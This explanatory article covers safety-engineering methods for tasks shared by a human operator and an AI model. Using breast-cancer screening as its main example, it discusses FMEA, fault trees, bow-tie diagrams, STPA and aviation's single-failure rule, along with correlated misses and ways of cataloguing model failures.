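# Failure-mode analysis for people working with AI: finding how each can fail and giving every unsafe failure a barrier

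## Failure modes, barriers and a task shared by a person and a model

Failure-mode analysis is a family of safety engineering methods for working out, before an accident happens, how a system can fail and what would keep the failure from causing harm. The analyst divides a task into steps, lists the ways each step can fail, and identifies the harm that could follow and any barriers against it. The best-known method, failure mode and effects analysis, began with military equipment. Analysts now also deal with systems in which a person, here called the operator, shares a task with an artificial intelligence (AI) model. For example, a radiologist reads X-rays with a program that marks suspicious spots, or a driver supervises a car that steers itself. Either the operator or the model can fail on a case the other gets right, or both can fail on the same case. A wrong output from the model can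 also lead the operator to abandon a correct judgement.

Failure-mode analysis uses five terms that are easy to confuse. A pipe on an oil platform, an example from Sklet (2006), *Safety barriers*, shows how they differ. The hazard is whatever has the power to do harm, here the flammable oil and gas inside the pipe, and it is present even when nothing goes wrong. A failure mode is a specific way in which a person, a model or a piece of equipment does not do what a task step requires. In this example, the pipe leaks. The cause is the reason for the leak, such as corrosion or a joint that a fitter assembled badly. The effect is what follows from the leak, such as a fire. A barrier is anything that prevents a failure, or detects it and stops it from causing harm, such as an inspection that finds the corrosion in time. A failure mode is unsafe if it can lead to harm when nothing stops it.

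Recording the failure mode rather than its cause helps an analyst find other causes and more barriers. An analyst who writes down the failure mode "leak" instead of the cause "corrosion" will think of badly fitted joints as well as better steel, and of gas detectors, which work whatever the cause.

Sklet places nine barriers between a corroded pipe and a worker's death. Five act before any gas escapes: monitoring of the pipe's condition, inspection, the fitter's check of their own work, a third-party check, and a leak test. The other four limit the consequences once gas is out. Shutting down the process keeps the leak small, disconnecting ignition sources keeps the gas from catching fire, a water deluge puts the fire out, and escape routes get people away. Whether a barrier counts as preventive depends on which event the analyst has chosen to prevent. For example, the deluge may well prevent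 a death, although it does not prevent the fire.

### Layers with holes

No barrier works every time, so engineers put several in a row. The nuclear industry calls this defence in depth, and it led to the most familiar picture in safety work, the Swiss cheese model. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the first version to a paper napkin in a pub in 1987. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes, and James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, added holes to them. Rob Lee, an air-safety investigator, later suggested the comparison with cheese.

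*Human error* (Reason, 2000), the article for doctors that made the Swiss cheese model famous, represents each layer of defence as a slice of cheese. Some layers are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns. Others consist of people, such as surgeons and pilots, or of procedures. Every layer has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. One hole seldom hurts anybody. Harm usually occurs when holes in many layers briefly line up and let a hazard reach a victim. Some holes come from active failures, which are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the patient or the system. Others come from latent conditions, such as understaffing or an untrustworthy alarm, which result from decisions by designers and managers and can lie dormant for years.

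The picture invites a comforting piece of arithmetic. If one layer lets through one error in ten, and so does the next, the two together seem to let through one in a hundred. That holds only if the layers fail independently, so that an error which has passed the first layer is no more likely than any other to pass the second. In general,

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

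If both layers are blind to the same tenth of errors, the last factor is 1 and the second layer adds nothing.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer whom Larouzee and Le Coze quote among the critics of the Swiss cheese model, objects that it assumes the barriers are independent. Many of its users do read it that way. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, describes holes that open and close at random and line up by chance. Reason is more careful in his own article. He writes that "far from being random, mishaps tend to fall into recurrent patterns", and he describes how the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another, so that the same few people opened several holes. Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model as a picture that people from different professions can share, and Reason never meant it as a theory that an experiment could refute. That seems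 a fair defence, but it also means that how often the holes in a particular system coincide has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from the picture.

Perneger also found that people overlook barriers that limit an error's consequences. Among 85 professionals who said they knew the model well, most of whom worked in health care quality, 61% agreed that a slice could represent a defence that prevents an error, but only 16.5% agreed that it could represent a procedure that reduces an error's consequences. The respondents were volunteers and were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues.

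### Reading mammograms

Breast screening suits this kind of analysis because the task is simple to describe, programmes record the outcomes, and many already have two people look at every case. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women every three years from about age 50 until they turn 71. A mammographer takes two X-rays, called mammograms, of each breast. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), the programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9 per 1,000 women.

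A reader, who may be a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, examines the images, compares them with any earlier ones, and decides whether to return the woman to routine screening or recall her. A recall is an invitation to further tests, not a diagnosis. The tests are a physical examination, more mammograms, an ultrasound scan and perhaps a biopsy. The NHS guidance on image reading, *Breast screening* (2024), requires each reader to report at least 4,000 screening cases a year. At the national rate, screening would find cancer in about 36 of those women, or roughly one in 110.

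The reader can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a recall where there is no cancer. *Your guide to NHS breast screening* (2025), the leaflet for women invited to screening, states that of every 100 women screened, 4 need further tests, and 1 of those 4 has cancer. The other 3 go through the worry and the tests although they don't have cancer. A false negative is a cancer that the reader misses.

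False negatives are harder to count, because nobody knows about them at the time. Programmes look for them among interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. About 3 women in every 1,000 screened in England develop one. When reviewers re-examine the earlier mammograms, they find no visible cancer in about 80% of cases, changes too subtle for most readers to have flagged in 13%, and a cancer that most readers would have caught in 7%. The NHS guidance on interval cancers, also called *Breast screening* (2024), uses "false negative" only for the 7%. An earlier NHS note, *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2020), used it for the whole 20%. With some 6,000 interval cancers a year, the 2024 definition gives about 420 missed cancers and the 2020 definition about 1,200. Neither figure includes missed cancers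 that grow so slowly that they are found only at the next screening.

Anyone who lists failure modes has to decide what counts as a failure, which depends on what the step requires. A broader definition is more useful when a model shares the task, because the model might detect subtle changes that most readers miss.

Double reading, in which two readers judge each case, is mandatory in the NHS programme and standard in much of Europe. It catches more cancers than a single reading but doubles the work. If the two readers disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides, which is called arbitration. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026) describes how, in Norway, cases that both readers consider suspicious are usually discussed in this way too, which helps to keep recalls down.

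A shortage of readers is one reason for bringing in AI. *Tackling the uptake challenge* (2026), an NHS England policy paper, reports a trial with nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, in which one specialist with AI does work that now takes two. A model can be used at several points in the task. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) distinguishes three: prompting, second reading, and triage (sorting cases by risk). The GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), used a fourth. Two people read every mammogram without seeing the model's opinion, and a third settled disagreements. If they decided against recall but the model had flagged the case, two or three senior readers looked again with the model's marks visible. They were instructed to recall women with subtle changes as well as obvious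 ones.

| Where the model enters | Who looks at the case | What happens if the model misses a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Two readers, both of whom see the model's marks | Either reader can still find it, though the lack of a mark may sway them |
| Second reading | One reader, with the model in place of the other | Only one person is left to find it |
| Sorting by risk | Two readers for high-risk cases, one for low-risk cases | The case may lose its second human reader |
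| Extra reading after the human decision | Two readers first, then the model | The outcome is the same as without the model |

### Why separate tests do not give the safety of the pair

The last column of the table shows part of the difficulty, which is that the same model, with the same laboratory test score, leaves a woman no worse off in one arrangement but removes a human reader in another.

The rest of the difficulty is which cases each party misses. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026), a position paper on laboratory safety, argues that testing an AI system alone misjudges how safe people will be when they work with it. The paper multiplies the miss rates of a person who spots 80% of hazards and a model that spots 70% (0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06), and concludes that the pair would spot 94%.

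At those rates, out of 100 cancers, the reader alone misses 20 and the model alone misses 30. If their misses don't overlap, no cancer is missed by both. If their misses are independent, 6 are missed by both. If the model also misses every cancer the reader misses, 20 are missed by both and the model adds nothing. The separate test results are the same in all three cases. Radpour's multiplication assumes independence, so it gives 6. The paper warns that errors become correlated when people defer to wrong outputs, and treats this as the most dangerous situation, but its projected gains don't account for it.

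The pair can also do worse than the reader alone. A reader who follows the model will miss 30. One who recalls a woman only when the model agrees will miss at least 30, and as many as 50 if the two sets of misses do not overlap. Testing the reader and the model separately cannot show which habit a reader will adopt, because the reader never sees the model's output in those tests.

*ESR Essentials* (2025), a set of recommendations by the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites two studies of one commercial model. On its own, the model outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. When radiologists read with its help, their sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, rose from 83% to 86%. Suppose that the model alone also caught about 83%, that its misses were independent of the readers', and that the readers acted on every correct mark. Sensitivity would then have been roughly 97%. The shortfall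 could come from overlapping misses or from readers dismissing correct marks. These two problems need different remedies, and these figures are not enough to tell which occurred.

False positives need the same treatment, particularly in screening, where they do more harm than in some other settings. Radpour regards them as friction, a minor problem compared with a missed hazard, and that may be right for a warning about static electricity in a laboratory. But nearly all the women who attend screening are healthy, so if the pair's false-positive rate rises by one percentage point, about ten more women in every 1,000 face tests they did not need. For comparison, the programme finds nine cancers in every 1,000 women. Recalling everyone whom either member of the pair suspected would miss the fewest cancers, but it could still be a bad way to run a screening service.

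### At least one barrier for every unsafe failure mode

A common-sense rule for making such a system safe is that each unsafe failure mode should have at least one barrier. An analyst can check this with a barrier table, which lists each unsafe failure mode with the barriers that act on it and the evidence that they work. In a table for ordinary double reading, the first entry might be the first reader missing a visible cancer, with the second reader as the barrier. Another entry would be a reader wanting to recall a healthy woman, with arbitration as the barrier.

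The rule can protect people only from the failure modes listed in the table. Someone who thinks of reading as just looking at images may omit the case where a reader judges the images correctly but enters the result for the wrong woman. As a barrier against this failure, the NHS requires readers to check that the paperwork, the records system and the image display all show the same person. Adding a model creates further failure modes that arise from how the reader and the model work together. For instance, a reader may hurry past an area because the model has not marked it.

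It also matters whether the barriers work when someone needs them. Every English screening unit has "second reader" in the same cell of the table, but the barrier differs between units. The NHS software lets each unit choose whether to hide the first reader's opinion from the second, and even when the software hides it, the opinion may be visible on the paperwork. The image-reading guidance cites evidence that hiding the opinion catches more cancers but also produces more false positives. Whatever the software settings, both readers may miss a tumour because it is faint. Arbitration will not normally catch it either, because both readers have passed the case as normal and there is no disagreement to settle.

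## How safety engineers find failures and attach barriers to them

A barrier table can only cover the failure modes that engineers find, and they search for these in two directions. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they take each step of a task in turn, suppose that it fails, and work forwards to the harm. In fault tree analysis, they start from the harm and work backwards to whatever could cause it. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a newer method, also starts from the harm, but analysts use it to look for accidents in which every part worked as designed.

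### Failure mode and effects analysis

The US armed forces published a procedure for failure-mode analysis in 1949. Contractors for the American space programme were using versions of it by the early 1960s, and civil aviation followed later that decade. Ford introduced it after the scandal over its Pinto car in the 1970s, and other carmakers also adopted it.

An FMEA team starts with a step-by-step map of the task and people who know the steps well. For each way a step can fail, the team fills in a worksheet line with the failure mode, its causes, its effects on the next step and the final outcome, and how anyone would notice it. A line for an aircraft's brakes might record that a leaking seal causes low pressure in a brake hose, which stops the left wheels from braking and makes the aircraft drift sideways on the runway. It would also record that a computer warns of the low pressure.

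A long worksheet needs an order of priority. Traditionally the team rates each line from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often the failure happens) and for detection. The detection scale runs the opposite way to what its name suggests, so a 10 means that the failure is the least likely to be caught. The product of the three ratings is the risk priority number, or RPN:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection.

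Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, apply this to a hospital that uses AI to read scans. A scanner produces images of a cancer patient, a model marks possible tumours, and physicians interpret the output and decide on treatment. The method comes from radiotherapy, where hospitals already run complex and sometimes unreliable machines safely. Five of the worksheet's lines look like this:

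| Failure and cause | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output is wrong because the model is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Model's output is wrong because the input was unsuitable | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Physician misinterprets the data through human error | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Physician misinterprets the data because the model's output is wrong | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |
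| Physicians choose the wrong treatment through miscommunication | 2 | 10 | 1 | 20 |

A model that is not robust performs badly on faulty or slightly altered input. The hospital in the example knows nothing about how robust its model is, so the worksheet reflects the worst case. The detection rating is 10 because there may be no sign that anything went wrong when the model fails to mark a tumour.

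On the first pass the team ignores any existing checks so that they do not bias the ratings. It then adds barriers to the lines with the highest scores and rates them again. Mercolli and colleagues suggest better training, a second signature on treatment decisions, and enough time to read each scan. If physicians then catch more of the model's errors, the detection rating of 10 falls, and so does the RPN. Even an unreliable model can therefore be part of a safe process if the rest of the process makes up for its errors.

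### The trouble with multiplying ranks

The ratings are ranks, like finishing places in a race, so they put failures in order without measuring how far apart they are. The first line scores 240 and the third 120, but that doesn't make the model twice as dangerous as the physician. On the occurrence scale in this example, rank 1 means a failure in fewer than 0.01% of cases and rank 10 means one in more than 5%. Between those two ranks, the rating rises tenfold while the frequency rises more than 500-fold.

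Even the order of the two lines depends on how the team numbers the scale. Suppose everyone agrees that a severity of 10, a catastrophe, is five times as bad as a severity of 8. The team could keep the 10, relabel the 8 as a 2, and give the milder outcomes numbers below 2. The outcomes would still be in the same order of severity, but the model's line would now score 3 × 2 × 10 = 60, putting it below the physician's line, which would still score 120.

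Multiplication can also rank a catastrophic failure below a less severe one. In the table, miscommunication that leads to the wrong treatment has the highest possible severity but scores 20, while unsuitable input has half the severity and scores 30. That order may be right if colleagues catch nearly every miscommunication, but then the ranking depends on a guess about how well they check each other. Mercolli and colleagues concede much of this. They describe the ratings as subjective, because reliable data are often missing, and ask whether multiplying them is meaningful at all.

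The fourth line has a different problem. It rates the occurrence of wrong output misleading physicians at 6, but no fault in the worksheet's AI step, including faulty data transfer, is rated above 4. Wrong output can't mislead physicians more often than it occurs, so the ratings agree only if several rarer faults add up to a 6. A team can easily overlook such a mismatch because it rates each line separately. The mismatch matters here because the fourth line is the one where the model's failure causes the physician's.

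One reply to the critics is to stop multiplying the ratings. Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) adds a ranking by criticality, often on a grid of severity against probability. People decide in advance whether each cell is low, moderate, high or unacceptable. In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the RPN in their joint handbook with an action priority table, where the team looks up its three ratings to find how urgently to act. Both approaches avoid the bad arithmetic, but their ratings are still guesses. Another reply is that the RPN was only meant as a rough way to sort a long list. That is reasonable as long as the team also examines every line with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, and does not treat a particular RPN as the border between safe and unsafe.

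For some engineers, the ranking is secondary. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA*, the method is mainly used to verify that the failure of a single component cannot be catastrophic, and it is best suited to detailed analysis of hardware.

### The healthcare version and its decision tree

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, adapted FMEA for health care in 2001. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *HFMEA* is a guide for hospital teams using the adapted method, healthcare failure mode and effect analysis. A team chooses a narrow topic, recruits members who know the process and at least one who doesn't, and diagrams the steps. It then looks for hazards and decides what to do about them.

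The team gives each failure mode a severity from 1 (minor) to 4 (catastrophic) and a probability from 1 (remote) to 4 (frequent). Catastrophic events include a death and an operation on the wrong patient. A remote event may happen once in 5 to 30 years and a frequent one several times in a year. The product is a hazard score of at most 16. It is still a product of ranks, but the team doesn't use it alone. It takes each failure mode through four questions, which the *HFMEA Decision Tree* (2003) lays out as a flow chart:

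1. Is the hazard score 8 or more? If so, go straight to question 3.
2. Is this a single-point weakness, meaning a step so critical that its failure will lead to an adverse event? If not, stop.
3. Does an effective control measure already exist? If so, stop.
4. Is the hazard so obvious that someone will discover it before it interferes with the task? If so, stop. If not, the team has to decide on an action.

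The second question keeps the team from dropping rare disasters, since a catastrophic event with a remote probability scores only 4 × 1 = 4. The third question is very close to the rule that every unsafe failure mode should have at least one barrier, since the VA defines an effective control measure as "a barrier that eliminates or substantially reduces the likelihood of a hazardous event". The VA's example is an anaesthesia machine whose gas connectors have different threads, so that nobody can attach the wrong gas.

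The VA's worked example is a blood test for prostate cancer, and one failure mode is a technician misreading the result. A confusing instrument display scored 8, had no control and was not obvious, so the remedy was new equipment. Another cause also scored 8, but the team could stop analyzing it because the laboratory already did not assign this task to technicians on a second consecutive shift. Poor lighting scored 2, and a fading bulb would be obvious.

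The decision tree is more lenient than the one-barrier rule. A failure mode with a low score needs no barrier unless it is a single-point weakness. A hazard may also pass because it is obvious, so the barrier is in effect the staff's alertness. And a team that reaches the stage of choosing an action may accept the risk instead. The VHA National Center for Patient Safety's *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)* (2021), a later edition of the guide, keeps these choices but requires a written reason when a team stops on a hazard that scored 8 or more. It also calls for evidence that an action worked. For example, after introducing a new way to assess patients' risk of falling, a hospital should count falls, not staff trained.

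Two features make the method awkward for a task like reading mammograms. The definition of a control measure covers only barriers that make the hazardous event less likely, so a team that follows it literally may leave out barriers that limit the harm afterwards. The top rating on the probability scale also covers too wide a range of error rates. For a mammogram reader in England with the minimum of 4,000 cases a year, an error in one case per 1,000 would happen about four times a year, which counts as frequent. An error in one case per 50 would get the same rating.

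### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome, which engineers call the top event. The analyst works out what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those things, and continues down to basic events that need no further explanation. A symbol called an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough to cause the event above, and an AND gate joins them when all of them have to happen.

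Take a screening unit in which one reader and one model each judge every case, and suppose that the unit recalls every woman whom either of them flags. The top event is that a woman with a visible cancer receives a normal result. It could happen because someone enters the result for the wrong woman (W). It could also happen because the reader misses the cancer (R) and the model misses it too (M):

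Top event = W OR (R AND M).

A cut set is any group of basic events that together produce the top event. It is minimal if removing any one of the events would prevent the outcome. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {W} and {R, M}. The pair {W, R} is also a cut set, but it is not minimal because W is enough without R. The minimal cut sets show how many things have to go wrong to produce the top event. If one contains only a single event, as {W} does, that failure alone leads to harm, so the analyst should look for a barrier there first.

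Mercolli and colleagues draw a similar tree for their hospital. A wrong output from the model leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also fail to notice it, so an AND gate joins the two events. Blocking either event prevents the wrong prescription, so the hospital could in principle, as they point out, put all its effort into making sure that physicians recognise every wrong output. This would be hard in practice, because the wrong output may already have influenced the physicians' judgement.

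An analyst who knows how likely each basic event is can also calculate the probability of the top event. For {R, M}, multiplying the two miss rates would again assume independence. If the reader and the model share a known weakness, the usual remedy is to give it an event of its own. Take the earlier example, in which the reader misses 20 out of 100 cancers and the model 30, and suppose that poor images hide 5 cancers from both. Call the poor image C. The tree becomes

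Top event = W OR C OR (R AND M),

where R and M now stand for misses with other causes. Of the 95 cancers on good images, the reader misses 15 and the model 25. If those misses are independent, both miss about 4 (95 × 15/95 × 25/95). Adding the 5 hidden cancers gives about 9 joint misses, compared with the 6 that come from multiplying the original rates. The structure of the tree has changed as well, because {C} is a minimal cut set with a single event.

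The calculation works only if somebody thinks of the poor image and can estimate how often it hides a cancer. An ordinary fault tree also has no line from M to R, so it cannot represent a reader who misses a cancer because the model did not mark it. An analyst can handle this by estimating how often the reader misses a cancer that the model has missed, but that number has to come from watching readers work with the model.

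### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram shows causes, barriers and consequences in one picture. The unwanted event sits in the middle, like the knot of a bow tie. Lines connect it to each cause on the left and each possible consequence on the right. The analyst draws barriers across these lines. Those on the left prevent the event, and those on the right limit the harm if it happens.

In a bow-tie diagram for a corroded pipe on an oil platform, the knot is the gas leak. Inspection and the leak test are on the left, and the shutdown, the water deluge and the escape routes are on the right. In breast screening, the knot could be a visible cancer that leaves the screening unit with a normal result. The lines on the left would start from a reader who overlooks the cancer, a model that does not mark it, and a clerical mix-up. There would be less on the right, where the woman may notice a lump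 and go to her doctor, or the next screening may find the cancer three years later.

That bare right-hand side shows that screening relies almost entirely on prevention, which is hard to see in a worksheet that has one column for all controls. The diagram is also easy to explain to people who would never read a fault tree. Its weakness is that it shows every barrier as separate, even if three of them depend on the same tired radiologist. Layers of protection analysis, a related method from the chemical industry, assigns a probability of failure to each barrier along a line, so its users have to show that the barriers are independent.

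### Accidents in which nothing has failed

Engineers build worksheets and fault trees from failures, but a system can do harm even when every part works as specified. For example, one rule in the VA's alert software automatically updates a patient's dosing weight, which doctors use to calculate drug doses, whenever somebody records a new measurement. Doctors on hospital wards value the rule because they often forget to enter the weight themselves, but cancer specialists want the weight to stay fixed for a course of chemotherapy. If a family doctor records a new weight during that course, the rule changes the dosing weight, the chemotherapy plan becomes inaccurate, and somebody has to review it by hand.

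STPA is meant to find problems like this. It treats safety as a matter of control and has four steps. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. Third, they work out when each instruction, or control action, would be unsafe. Finally, they write scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could happen, for instance because a message never arrived or a doctor no longer trusts the alerts.

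The third step uses a fixed checklist of four types. The table gives an example of each from the VA analysis and a possible counterpart from breast screening.

| Type of unsafe control action | VA alert software | Breast screening with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the instruction when the situation needs it | No alert appears because the server is overloaded | The model puts no mark on a visible cancer |
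| The instruction itself creates the hazard | An alert appears although the data behind it are out of date | The model marks healthy tissue and the reader recalls the woman |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The alert appears after the doctor has signed the order | The marks appear before the reader has formed an opinion |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The alert disappears before the doctor can respond | The reader stops searching after checking the marks |

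The method can find failures that a team would have no reason to list if it asked only how the model can fail. In the third screening example, marks that appear too early could change how the reader searches, even if every mark is correct.

Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, carried out this analysis of the VA's decision-support system. The software follows fixed rules, for example by warning a doctor who prescribes a drug that clashes with another, and it does not learn from data as an AI model does. The researchers interviewed the people who run it and found that most of the weaknesses lay in the organisation around the software:

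- Three or four people looked after about 4,000 rules.
- Nobody had the job of checking whether a rule still matched current medical guidelines or did any good. Many groups wrongly assumed that the health IT team did this.
- The IT team usually learned that a rule was broken when a clinician chose to report it.
- The detailed logs disappeared after 30 days, so an older fault was hard to trace.
- About a third of the rules came from the software's supplier, and some were several versions out of date.
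- When the VA investigated an incident in which a rule had played a part, the IT team did not hear the results.

Clinicians overrode about 90% of alerts. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the system also counts an override when an alert offers only an "OK" button. But nobody was responsible for separating these from real overrides, so the VA could not tell how many useful warnings its doctors were dismissing. A barrier table would list "alert" as the barrier for many dangerous prescriptions, but nobody would know whether the alert still worked.

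These findings would apply just as well to a hospital that uses an AI model, because someone there also needs to own the model, watch its performance and keep its logs. The study has limits as evidence for STPA. Its team included Nancy Leveson, who created the method, and did not compare the results with those of an FMEA on the same system. Some findings, such as the 30-day logs, are facts about the organisation, while others are scenarios that could happen. Thomas and colleagues warn that their lists are not exhaustive. STPA also gives no probabilities, so a team with a hundred scenarios still has to decide which to deal with first.

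### The aviation rule

Under the regulation in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner's systems must be extremely improbable and "must not result from a single failure". Catastrophic means that several people would die, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Extremely improbable means that nobody expects the condition to occur in the whole working life of all aircraft of that type. Separate rules cover a few cases, such as jammed flight controls.

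The two requirements apply together, so a manufacturer cannot argue that a part is too reliable to need a backup. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide to complying with the rule, tells designers to assume that any single element may fail during any flight, "regardless of its probability". The 1988 version of the guide, *AC 25 1309 1A*, gave the same instruction.

The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that "cannot be shown to be independent from each other". While the agency was drafting the rule, the aircraft maker Bombardier asked for a narrower definition, covering one occurrence that affects one component. The FAA refused because it wants a shared fault that disables several components to count as one failure. A manufacturer can therefore count two backup systems as separate only if it can show that no single cause will disable both.

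The regulation also covers latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur. If two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical, that the remaining risk is remote once the hidden failure is present, and that the probabilities of the hidden failures add up to no more than 1 in 1,000. A comparable case in screening would be a model that stops marking one kind of tumour after a software update, leaving only one party looking for that tumour while the unit believes there are two.

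Under the FAA's definition, the screening unit would have to treat the cut set {R, M}, in which the reader and the model both miss a cancer, as a single failure rather than a double one, unless it could show that their misses are independent. This standard is stricter than one barrier per failure mode, and better where a mistake can kill.

The rule does not apply directly to people. The FAA calls a pilot's mistake an "error", which may cause a failure or change its effects but is not itself a failure. A separate paragraph requires designers to give the crew timely warnings and to minimise crew errors. Aviation therefore has no existing rule that a single human mistake must never be catastrophic, and applying the principle to a radiologist and a model extends it.

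### Choosing a method

The methods answer different questions, and an analyst of a shared task will usually need more than one.

| Question | Method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How can each step fail, and what happens then? | FMEA or FMECA | The team considers one failure at a time |
| Which failures in a hospital process still need action? | HFMEA | Failures with low scores may get no barrier |
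| Which combinations of failures lead to a particular harm? | Fault tree | The analyst has to think of shared causes and supply the probabilities |
| Where are the barriers, before and after the event? | Bow-tie diagram | Barriers look separate even when they are not |
| How could the system do harm with every part working? | STPA | It gives no probabilities or order of priority |

For a small clinic with time for only one analysis, an FMEA of the whole task is probably the best start, because it forces people to write down every step. More analysis should follow, because engineers normally fill in the worksheet assuming that only one failure exists at a time and everything else works normally. This assumption keeps the work manageable. If the reader and the model can each fail in 20 ways, the worksheet needs 40 lines, but covering every pair of one human and one model failure would take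 400.

In the screening unit, the table would list the model as the barrier for "reader misses a visible cancer" and the reader as the barrier for "model misses a visible cancer". Each entry is correct under the assumption that the other party is working normally. The table has no line for a cancer that both miss, which gets past both barriers, but it looks complete because every listed failure mode has a barrier. To find such cases, the analyst has to add "reader and model miss the same cancer" as a separate failure mode. Neither the reader nor the model can be its barrier, and the analyst has to determine its frequency by comparing their misses case by case.

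## Listing the ways the AI model can fail

To compare a reader's misses with a model's, an analyst needs to know what each can get wrong and in which cases. For the model, the analyst can start from what the task requires of it, without knowing how it works inside. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down what the model must deliver at each step of the task, to whom and by when.
2. For each output, ask how it could be absent, wrong, misplaced, late, unstable or wrongly confident.
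3. Name the conditions that bring each failure on, such as a patient group, a make of scanner, a software version or an unusual input.
4. Measure how often the failure happens under those conditions.
5. Record whether the operator could see it at the time.

Suppose a model marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a reader. It must put a mark on every visible cancer, in the right place and on the right woman's images, before the reader reports the case. The table gives a made-up example of each kind of failure.

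| Output is | Example | Possible condition | Could the reader see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The model never processes the images, so there are no marks | A scanner that the software does not support | Only if the screen shows "no result" differently from "nothing found" |
| Wrong | There is no mark on a visible cancer | Dense breast tissue | No, unless the reader finds the cancer unaided |
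| Misplaced | The marks belong to another woman's images | A fault in data transfer | Perhaps, if the marks fall in odd places |
| Late | The marks arrive after the reader has reported the case | An overloaded server | Yes, but too late to help |
| Unstable | A slightly different exposure would remove the mark | A score close to the cut-off | No, because the reader sees only one version |
| Wrongly confident | A harmless scar gets a very high score | Earlier surgery | Yes, if the reader checks the woman's history |

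The analyst uses the condition in the third column to choose which cases to test. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a scheme for reviewing errors by clinical AI, records what triggered a failure separately from how the model went wrong. One of its example cases involves methotrexate, a drug that can be dangerous if a patient takes a weekly dose every day. The trigger is that the medication history is incomplete and the patient reports that a pill bottle from elsewhere lists a daily dose. The model goes wrong by relying on the bottle. A hospital that has recorded the trigger knows to test the model on patients with incomplete histories.

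Measuring how often a failure occurs takes enough cases of the right kind. If a failure never appears in *n* independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Finding no such failure in 300 mammograms therefore suggests a rate below about 1%. But if only 30 of them came from an old scanner, the failure could still affect up to about 10% of that scanner's images.

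The last column records what the reader could have seen, but a reader may not notice it. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health, describes simulations in which AI drafted physicians' replies to patients. When the draft on the screen contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it.

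### Why average accuracy is not a failure mode

Average accuracy summarises many cases, so it doesn't identify a specific failure mode, such as a missing mark in a particular case, that an analyst could put a barrier against.

Suppose a model finds 900 out of 1,000 cancers. If 100 of the cancers were on images from an old scanner and the model missed 60 of those, it missed only 40 of the other 900. Its sensitivity is 90% overall, but 40% on the old scanner and about 96% elsewhere. Knowing the separate figures gives a screening unit a reason to replace the scanner or give its images to two human readers, which the overall figure alone would not.

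Language models show the same unevenness. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) stress-tests models that rewrite radiology reports in plain language. GPT-5-mini failed on 21% of descriptive terms overall but on 24 of 46 instances (52%) of "suspicious", a word that patients need to understand correctly.

An average also leaves out how serious the errors are. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested an AI scribe, a program that takes notes for a clinician, on video recordings of simulated medication histories. The scribe got 98% of 2,160 data points right. Its 46 errors included nine wrong dates of birth and a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergy. These two kinds of error need different barriers, because software can check a date of birth against the hospital's records, but somebody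 may have to ask the patient about allergies.

### Six questions for each exchange

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method for finding such failures while a system is still being designed. Analysts draw a diagram of the task with separate lanes for the person and the machine, showing how each observes, orients, decides and acts. They apply a general list of failure modes to every point where one passes something to the other. They then adapt the list to the application and trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. *Toward a Human-Centered Uml for Risk Analysis* had already examined each message in 2004, using an FMECA table with a column for ways to detect the failure while the system is running.

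When the machine gives information to the person, Larwood and colleagues ask six questions about its output. The examples from mammography are additions.

| Quality | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable response to an input from a given population? | The model misses more cancers in one age group |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable responses follow a persistent pattern? | The misses are mostly of one type of tumour |
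| Variability | Does the same input always get the same response? | Two runs on the same images give different marks |
| Stability | How much does a small change in the input alter the output? | A slight shift in the woman's position removes a mark |
| Uncertainty | How does the system deal with uncertain inputs and report its own confidence? | A blurred image gets as firm a score as a sharp one |
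| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually at the edge of the conditions the system was designed for? | Performance collapses on a new type of scanner |

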